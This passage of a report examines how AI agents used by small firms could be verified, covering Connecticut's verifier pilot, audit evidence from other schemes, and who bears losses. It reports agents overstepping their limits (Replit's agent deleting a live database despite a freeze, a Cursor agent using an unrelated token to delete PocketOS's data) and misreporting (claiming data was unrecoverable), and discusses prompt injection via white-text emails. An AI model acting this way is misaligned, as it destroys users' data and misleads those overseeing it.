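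### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will try to improve the supply of auditors rather than require firms to hire one. Its Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI models against standards for preventing harm.

SB 5 set the pilot to run from July 2027 to June 2030, but legislators replaced that section within weeks. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *HB 5222 Amendment* (2026), the pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031. HB 5222 is now Public Act 26-100, according to the University of Connecticut's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026).

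An organisation seeking approval must describe which harms it intends to prevent. For each risk, it proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it, a target and a way to keep checking that a model meets the target. For prompt injection, for example, it might propose that an agent should obey no more than 1 in 1,000 hostile emails in a specified test. The organisation must also describe its staff's qualifications, its methods and its policies on conflicts of interest.

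So the verifiers draft their own standards, though supporters usually describe the model differently. In a statement from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield says that the "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts check them. Connecticut's department can refuse an application with weak targets, but it must do so "within available appropriations", so it isn't guaranteed extra money for experts. Two approved verifiers could also set different limits for the same risk, and a firm would have reason to prefer the looser one.

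The replacement text seems to have moved this responsibility further towards the verifiers. The original version, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), required the department to sign a memorandum of understanding with each verifier, defining the verifier's scope and setting minimum auditing standards. The new version drops the memorandum and has the verifier set the minimum standards itself. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions "substantially similar", which is fair for most of the section but understates this change.

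An approved verifier must share data with the department, report every year, and require its clients to take part in a way that is transparent to the public. When a client makes a material change to a model, including to its training data, intended use or deployment context, the verifier must reassess the model and suspend the verification if necessary. This suits AI better than a certificate that lasts a year regardless of changes.

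The section has few rules on independence. A verifier must be an "independent third-party entity", which the section doesn't define, and the department can withdraw approval from one that isn't. The section doesn't determine who chooses or pays the verifier, limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one client, or explicitly stop a verifier from selling repairs. The department could address these points when it reviews each applicant's conflict-of-interest policy.

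The main penalty for lax work is losing approval. The commissioner may withdraw it if the verifier's process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods. But the pilot lasts only three and a half years. If a lenient verifier has 20 clients and a strict one has 10, at the same yearly fee, the lenient one could lose its approval halfway through and still earn as much as the strict one earns in the whole pilot. Losing approval is a stronger deterrent if the verifier hopes to continue after 2031 or has a wider reputation to protect.

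The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after it starts. If ten models had been verified for a full year by then, and each had a 5% yearly chance of causing serious harm, there would be a 60% chance that none had caused any. The evaluators could learn a lot from the verifiers' methods and from how many firms joined, but very little about whether verification prevents harm.

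### What a certificate does in court

If someone sues a verified firm for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the firm can show the court evidence of its verification, as long as the evidence concerns a risk within the verifier's state-approved scope. The statute doesn't specify how much weight the court should give this evidence, so the firm can still lose.

The firm can't use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a required correction.

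This benefit fits the shop's risks badly. The pilot's stated purposes include preventing "data privacy harms", but the provision on evidence covers only private claims for injury or property damage. A customer whose address leaked would have to show that the leak counted as injury or property damage, which may be difficult. When white text makes the agent pay out five false refunds, the shop itself loses the money and may have no opponent in court.

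### Developer or deployer?

The text is unclear about whether a small deployer could take part. It refers to "any person whose artificial intelligence model has been verified", and companies count as persons. But it doesn't define "model" or specify when a model belongs to someone. The shop's agent has its own instructions, tools and refund limits, but Anthropic or another developer owns the underlying model.

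Other states use broader wording. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* refers to AI "models or artificial intelligence applications", and the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) orders a study that covers both. A refund agent fits the word "application" much more easily. Connecticut's omission of that word suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of developers, although the mention of deployment context would make little sense if use were irrelevant.

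Developers are therefore the most clearly eligible, followed by small software companies that train or adapt their own model. The kitchen shop probably isn't eligible unless a verifier proposes a programme for finished agents and the department accepts it. Even then, the cost could rule the shop out, because the section gives small firms no discount or subsidy. A verifier with the choice would probably also rather assess one model used by thousands of shops than assess each shop separately.

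### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

The argument for licensed private verifiers starts from the premise that officials usually know less about AI systems than the companies that build them, and that detailed rules can be out of date before they take effect. Under Hadfield's proposal, which she calls regulatory markets, the government sets the desired outcomes and companies pay licensed private regulators to work out how to reach them. Verifiers compete, so in theory they look for cheaper and better tests. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a related version, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

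AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these proposals, which is the auditee-pays problem again. Hadfield's version partly answers this objection because the government can withdraw a licence. But licensing ensures a minimum quality only if the government notices when a verifier falls below it, and New York's department found one problem where state auditors found 17. Another answer is to have someone other than the developer assign and pay the verifiers, as researchers tried with pollution auditors.

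AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would make the organisation that assesses the risk also pay for its mistakes. If a developer's product has a 4% yearly chance of causing $10 million in claims, the expected cost is $400,000 a year. A verifier that charges $100,000 earns that fee whether or not it notices the risk. An insurer that wrongly estimates the chance at 1% might charge $100,000 for cover and lose an average of $300,000 a year, so it has good reason to pay for careful tests. The developer can still choose the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that wins customers through careless assessments loses money on them.

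This is an advantage over a flat fee, but it has important limits. An insurer pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim, so it has little reason to prevent losses that nobody can prove or that fall on people who don't sue. It also can't pay more than it has, so an insurer with $500 million in capital has no more at stake in a $50 billion catastrophe than in a $500 million one. And an insurer may hand the testing to a company that pays none of the claims, as Beazley and others appear to do with AIUC. Compulsory insurance would bring that arrangement more customers without changing who bears the loss.

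Legislators have tried several versions of independent verification:

| Scheme | Who would take part | What follows from verification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Firms that choose to | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Takes effect October 2027 |
| California's SB 813 | Developers that choose to | A shield from liability for harm | Failed in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest developers, by law | Audits of risk management, with reports to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

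SB 813 offered developers the largest benefit, a liability shield for meeting standards set by a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited. The shield would have made a lenient certificate extremely valuable, and the injured person would have borne the cost of the verifier's mistake. Connecticut's smaller benefit gives firms less reason to join but also less reason to look for a lenient verifier.

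The FRONTIER Act would avoid low participation by making audits compulsory. It grew out of a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which already had a section on audits by verification organisations. Under the bill, developers would still hire their own verifiers. Small deployers wouldn't have to do anything, though they could benefit if the audits made the underlying models safer.

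### Britain's slower approach

The UK government chose to work on the assessors first. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting the firms that sell them. It considered professional certification or registration the most promising route, but judged it too early because technical standards for AI assurance are still immature. Certifying assessors now could endorse poor methods and give buyers false confidence. The department therefore planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a framework of the skills that assessors need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Kim and colleagues likewise describe standardised training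 and accreditation for AI auditors as at an early stage. This approach does little for anyone buying a review now. The kitchen shop's owner can't learn from a code of ethics whether a freelancer tested the white text, and people who don't intend to follow a voluntary code will find it easiest to sign. The skills framework could be more useful to her, because she could ask a freelancer to show which of the listed skills he has used on an agent that moves money.

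## Three older schemes: pollution audits, privacy seals and Cyber Essentials

Nobody has yet measured whether checking an AI agent makes it safer, but researchers have measured the effects of three older schemes with similar problems. One audits factories for pollution, one gave privacy seals to websites, and the third, Cyber Essentials, certifies the computer security of small British firms.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

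Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, though the scheme's other rules look strict. An audit team needs fresh approval every two years and can audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

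The prices alone gave reason to doubt the audits. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 at the exchange rate of the time, but plants reported paying about $480 on average. People in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200, a price at which an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

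1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and sampled the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

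The other plants stayed under the old rules. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured a sample of those plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

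| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

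Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punishes plants. It used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where a reading was only slightly over. Truthful reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly when they were likely to lead to harsh penalties.

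The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the fall, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules, so better auditors did little about plants that avoided the system.

### Why no single reform gets the credit

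Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money without doing better audits. If it had only re-checked readings, an auditor known for leniency would still have won more clients. If it had only assigned auditors, the old fee wouldn't have covered the cost of taking the samples.

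Judging by the timing, both the accuracy bonus and the re-checks probably helped. Pollution readings from auditors under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had re-checked one of their clients in that group. But the researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the package as a whole.

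Nobody knows what re-checks alone would have achieved, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only the cheapest part of the package. The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, against a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

### Re-checking an agent review

Random re-checks are still the most promising feature to copy. If a second tester repeats one in five reviews at the same price, the average cost of a $1,200 review rises by 20%, or $240. A re-check might have exposed the kind of conduct alleged at Delve, because the second accountant would have looked for evidence that the tests took place.

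Someone would need the power to impose this. Gujarat's regulator approved the changes and had members on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Most places have no such regulator for AI agents. A marketplace, a large insurer or a state that licenses verifiers could assign testers and pay them from a common fund, but a vendor that disliked this could often go elsewhere.

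The harder problem is that agent testing has no standard measurement for a second tester to repeat. The colleges and the auditors used the same equipment and procedures, whereas two honest red-teamers would write different hostile emails and get different results. Even if they sent identical emails, their results could differ by chance. If an agent obeys 2% of hostile emails, a tester who sends 100 has a 13% chance of finding no failures, so a second tester who finds three hasn't shown that the first was lazy.

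Averages across many clients would reveal more, and the bonus in Gujarat also used averages. Suppose a tester sends 100 emails to each of six clients and reports no failures. If the true failure rate is 2% at all six, the chance that an honest tester would find no failures is less than 1 in 100,000. This check works only if all testers draw on the same pool of emails, and someone would have to keep refreshing that pool.

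Two testers should agree on some facts about an agent, such as what the kitchen shop's administrator key can open and whether a $201 refund goes through when the cap is $200. A re-checking scheme could start with these facts, but the re-checks would have to come soon after the audit. The typical re-check in Gujarat came ten days later, and by then a shop could have changed its agent's model, instructions and refund cap.

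### A seal that marked the worse websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites from the late 1990s. A site paid up to $7,999 a year, described its own privacy practices and displayed the seal, often on the page where visitors typed their details. Microsoft and eBay used the seal. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

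Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on an isolated virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' public lists of members.

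| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In these data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious of the site.

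Edelman explains this by adverse selection. The seal was easy to get, and sites that visitors had reason to distrust stood to gain a lot from it. TRUSTe did little to remove bad members. It had revoked only two seals in ten years, and it had not concluded that any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

There are some reasons for caution. Sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and they may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman looked only at such sites, the estimated effect shrank by about half. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also judged behaviour that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal.

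TRUSTe replied that an accreditation programme will err towards calling companies trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor sometimes errs the other way. It also objected to Edelman's four example sites, saying that two had left the programme and a database error had put a third on its list. This objection weakens the examples more than the overall result, since removing three sites from the 50 would only lower the rate to about 5.1%.

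BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. The table gives only weak evidence that its members were more trustworthy. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and there is about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer by luck. Among sites with forms or downloads, members were estimated to be less trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants. It issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants.

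TRUSTe's members may have got worse over time. Edelman used archived lists and found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests a risk for new agent certificates such as AIUC-1, because the first companies to earn one may be unusually careful, and later applicants can benefit from the reputation those companies gave it.

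### Over a thousand skipped checks

TRUSTe told visitors to its website that it recertified every member each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified sites. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

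The payment works out at less than $200 per skipped check, which is small compared with a yearly fee of up to $7,999. The skipped checks mostly came after Edelman's data, so they can't explain his result. But they show how long a certifier can allegedly neglect its promises, even public ones, before a regulator acts.

### An open list for agents that change weekly

Edelman could study TRUSTe's members without its permission because TRUSTe published their names and anyone could sign up to a website with a throwaway email address. Agent certifiers could allow the same scrutiny by publishing a list of certified products and requiring each vendor to give researchers a test account, since attacking a vendor's live agent without permission could be illegal. A researcher could then send instructions hidden in white text to 50 certified agents and 50 uncertified ones and compare the failure rates.

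However, the agent that the researcher tests may no longer be the one that earned the certificate. If a vendor changes its agent every week, a quarterly retest examines only one version in 13. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include two people from AIUC, warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that audit findings state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The proposal is for the largest AI developers, but the same idea could work for a refund agent.

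A certificate might name the model, the tools and the refund limits, and lapse when any of them changes. If every reworded instruction also cancelled it, a vendor that makes weekly changes would hardly ever be certified. But minor rewording can affect whether an agent follows instructions in white text, so ignoring rewording isn't safe. A reasonable compromise would be to run a cheap automated test after every change and bring in a human tester when the agent gets a new tool or more access.

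### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations of any size from common attacks over the internet. It covers ordinary computer systems and has five controls, which Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes roughly as follows:

- **Firewalls** let the internet reach only the services that a firm needs to expose.
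- **Secure configuration** removes weaknesses and unnecessary functions from computers and network devices.
- **User access control** gives accounts only to authorised people, and only the access they need.
- **Malware protection** stops known malware and untrusted software from running.
- **Security update management** fixes known faults in software and devices.

Cyber Essentials has two levels of certification. At the basic level, a firm answers a questionnaire, a board member signs off the answers, and an assessor reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus uses the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

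A British shop with ten employees would pay £440 plus VAT for the basic level, and one with fewer than ten would pay £320. Forensic Control (2026), which sells both levels, charges the larger shop £1,600 plus VAT for the tested level. A UK-based firm with a turnover below £20 million can also get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost if it certifies its whole organisation. The insurance includes a 24-hour legal and technical helpline for use after an attack.

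The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, runs the scheme with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. More than 350 companies now assess or advise firms under it, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. A private company, IASME, licenses the certifiers and charges each one £550 a year, which covers auditing them and some support. That can't pay for much auditing, though IASME also receives a fee for each certificate.

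The scheme doesn't fully separate advice from assessment. Ten of the 33 users whom Pye Tait Consulting interviewed said their certifier regularly gave them useful guidance. The evaluation counts this as a benefit, and it probably is one for a small firm. But this guidance also means some assessors judge work they helped with, as AIUC does.

### What the five controls can stop

The most favourable evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from a laboratory study, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), which analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. According to the government's evaluation, the scheme's five controls mitigated 99% of these vulnerabilities, and none were mitigated without the controls.

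This shows what the controls can do when they are in place and working, but not how many certified firms keep them working all year. "Mitigated" can also include partial mitigation. In 2019, Such, Ciholas and colleagues studied 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully mitigated 69%, partly mitigated 29% and did nothing about 1.5%.

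Real attacks are a harder test of Cyber Essentials. The dissertation *Mind the security gap* cites high-profile breaches at British organisations that held the certificate at the time. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 breaches to find where controls could have protected the victims. Starting from breaches captures whatever the attackers did, which a list of software faults may leave out.

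The government's evaluation of Cyber Essentials mostly measured opinions. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never certified. 82% of the users were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the organisations that had never certified were similarly confident in their own security, which the consultants put down partly to overconfidence. Among firms that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% said incidents had fallen and 57% said it was too hard to tell. Many firms therefore can't judge how much protection they bought, even after certifying.

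### Fewer claims, or more careful firms?

Insurance claims are better evidence because they record actual losses. The evaluation cites an NCSC figure, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister put the reduction at 92% and said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security.

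The figures don't prove that, because firms choose whether to certify. A firm that already installs updates promptly will find certification easier and is also less likely to be hacked. Suppose careful firms have a 1% yearly chance of making a claim and careless firms a 5% chance, and that the certificate itself does nothing:

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Average chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
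| Certified | 90% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Not certified | 30% | 70% | 3.8% |

Certified firms would make 63% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. If certification also halved each certified firm's risk, their average risk would fall to 0.7%, and the gap would grow to 82%. A true reduction of 50% could therefore produce a gap close to the official figure of 80%.

The evaluation contains signs of this kind of selection. Users said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, with scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. They were also more worried about attacks than firms that had never certified, and 26% of them used the security standard ISO 27001, compared with 11% of the others. Selection could also work in the other direction, because larger firms certify more often and may be more attractive to attackers.

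A randomised trial could settle much of this. The government could offer free certification to half of a group of uncertified firms and compare the two halves' claims a year later. With about 1,500 firms in each half, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the chance of a claim from 3% to 1.5%, if every firm accepted the offer. At £440 each, the certificates would cost £660,000. There are plenty of firms to recruit, since fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

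Selection seems to have made TRUSTe's seal look worse and may make Cyber Essentials look better, probably partly because the two certificates attract different firms. A dishonest website could use TRUSTe's seal to reassure its victims. The most common main reason users gave for first getting Cyber Essentials was that a government contract required it (35%), and qualifying for such a contract does little for a firm that wants to steal from its customers. Selection could make an agent certificate look better or worse, depending on who wants it and how hard it is to get.

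### What a few hundred pounds could buy

The feature of Cyber Essentials most worth copying is its short, fixed list of controls at a price a small firm can afford. A similar list for agents could cover payment limits, key access, human approval and logs. The kitchen shop's owner could work through it in an afternoon, and it would deal with the administrator key. The list would also go out of date more slowly than a set of attacks, because a refund cap works whatever the hostile email contains.

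The Cyber Essentials rule on user access would cover an agent's administrator key if the assessor treated the agent as a user. But like most of the controls in a SOC 2 report, the scheme's five controls don't deal directly with instructions hidden in white text in a customer's email.

A fee of £440 is too little to cover testing for white text. At £100 an hour, it buys less than four and a half hours of work, even before IASME takes its share. That is enough to review a questionnaire, but not to write hostile emails for one shop, repeat each 20 times and check the results. The £1,600 price of Cyber Essentials Plus is probably closer to the minimum for a modest test by a person, and many small firms wouldn't pay that every year.

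Shops that use the same product could share the cost of testing it. If 300 shops rent the same refund agent, a £9,000 test costs each of them £30. Each shop would then need to check only its own settings. The weak point is the self-assessment, because an owner who doesn't know what her agent's key gives it access to may honestly give the wrong answer. The vendor's software could read the key's permissions and the refund cap and fill in those answers for her.

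## Who pays when an agent causes harm

When an AI agent causes harm, whoever suffers the loss bears it unless a law, a contract or an insurance policy requires someone else to pay. A Cyber Essentials certificate can come with insurance, but most checks of an AI agent come with no promise of payment if the agent causes harm.

### An airline and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't cover completed trips. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule.

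In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

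The rest of the decision follows the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care, but it gave misleading information and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in total. The damages look C$10 too low, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and the tribunal used C$1,630.36.

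As Business Law Today points out, this wasn't a court decision, and courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. But the central point, that an AI agent isn't an independent actor, is likely to last. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission took the same position in September 2026, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). If the kitchen shop's agent promises a customer a refund, the shop should expect to pay it.

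The law is less clear when an agent harms a stranger. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found no clear answer after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, and according to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

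The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim sooner.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began to separate test databases from live ones and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. SaaStr accepts some blame because it had not realised that its test and live versions used the same database.

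Replit promises much less in its terms than Masad offered. Its commercial agreement (Replit, 2026), which is newer than the incident, supplies the platform "as is". Its one performance warranty is that the platform will work "materially in accordance with the Replit documentation". Fees are non-refundable, and Replit caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Since Lemkin had used the agent for only about nine days, a full refund would have been roughly the most SaaStr could claim under those terms.

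Replit has separate, harsher terms for non-commercial users. In the September 2026 version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages*, Replit disclaims liability even for direct damages, as far as the law allows. Those terms could apply to an owner who builds a business tool on a personal account.

A similar incident in April 2026 affected more people. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, on a routine task in a test environment. The agent had a problem with a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at Railway, its hosting provider. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

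PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records and emails. On Sunday, Railway recovered the missing data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

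The two companies disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says Railway never warned him it could delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but admits the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to such deletions. Abdelwahab mentions no payment to PocketOS. Crane had contacted lawyers before the recovery.

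In both cases, written instructions prohibited what the agent did, but its access allowed it. PocketOS's token was much like the kitchen shop's administrator key, and a review of credentials could have found the token.

### Down the contract chain

Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a small platform for $300 a month, and the platform pays a developer for the model. After an update, the agent starts telling customers that they can return a pan within a year for a full refund. Because of this promise, 300 customers buy a $100 pan, and all of them return it. The shop also loses $20,000 in profit while it takes its website down to fix the problem. The total loss is $50,000.

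If a court follows *Moffatt*, the customers can recover their $30,000 from the shop, provided they claim it. Moffatt waited 15 months for about C$800. If half of the 300 customers give up, that half will lose $15,000.

The shop would then turn to the platform. Under terms like Replit's, it has to overcome three obstacles:

- **Warranty.** The shop must show that the platform broke a promise. If the documentation warns that answers may be wrong, a wrong answer may not break any.
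- **Excluded losses.** Replit's agreement rules out claims for lost profits and interruption of business, which removes the $20,000.
- **Cap.** Whatever remains can't exceed a year's fees, which here come to $3,600.

The model developers use similar caps. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic limits its liability to business customers to twelve months' fees and excludes lost profits and lost data. It reports that OpenAI's cap is twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, and that Google's cap for the Gemini API is "the amount you paid us" over a similar period. If the shop rents the agent through a platform, it has no contract with the developer, so the platform would have to make the claim against the developer.

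| Situation | Shop bears | Platform bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody broke a promise | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The platform is at fault | $46,400 | $3,600 | $0 |
| The developer is at fault and reimburses the platform | $46,400 | $0 | $3,600 |
| The shop buys the model directly for $480 a year, and the developer is at fault | $49,520 | – | $480 |
| The platform is at fault and its cap is ten times the fees | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

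The table assumes that all 300 customers claim and that a court counts the $30,000 as direct damages, which the platform would probably dispute. The shop can't recover its lost profit even with the higher cap in the last row.

Faults in a shared product can also expose the platform to large losses. If the same update affects 100 shops, the platform could owe them $360,000. If the platform pays the developer $60,000 a year for all its customers together, it can recover at most $60,000 and has to find the other $300,000, which a small platform might not have.

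Indemnities are promises to cover someone else's legal claims, and they can shift the loss back to the shop. Replit defends its customers against claims that the platform infringed a patent or copyright. A customer must defend Replit if the customer's use of the platform "violates applicable law or harms a third party", and Replit's cap limits only what Replit owes. Under a similar clause, if one of the 300 buyers sued the platform, the shop could have to pay for both sides' lawyers.

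According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's liability cap has exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. But under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, beta features come without indemnities, and a small firm trying new agent features may not notice that they are labelled "beta".

Other sellers of agents hold the user responsible even more explicitly. Teamly, a small agent platform, makes users "solely responsible" for everything their agents produce. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* leave it to the customer to decide when a person should review the output. A large customer can negotiate such terms, but a shop that pays $300 a month usually has to accept them or go elsewhere.

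### Whether the checker pays

Open-source checkers usually come under standard licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which provide the software without warranty and disclaim nearly all liability. This is reasonable for a free tool, since few people would publish one if each missed attack could bankrupt them. But it means a pass from a free checker gives the shop no claim on anyone.

A consultant has a contract with the shop and generally has to work with reasonable care. Missing a fault isn't enough to make her liable, since careful testers miss things too. The shop would have to show that a competent tester would have found the fault and that the shop would then have fixed it. If the consultant charged $9,000 and capped her liability at the fee, the most she could owe is $9,000. Even if she paid all of that and the platform paid $3,600, the shop would still bear $37,400 of the loss.

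Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays only what a consultant legally owes clients for faulty work. If the contract caps her liability at $9,000, the shop can't get more than $9,000 from her or her insurer, even if she carries a $1 million policy. An owner who asks whether a consultant is insured should also ask her to raise the cap, ideally to the policy limit. These policies usually cover only claims made while they are in force, so a freelancer who has since closed his business may have no cover left.

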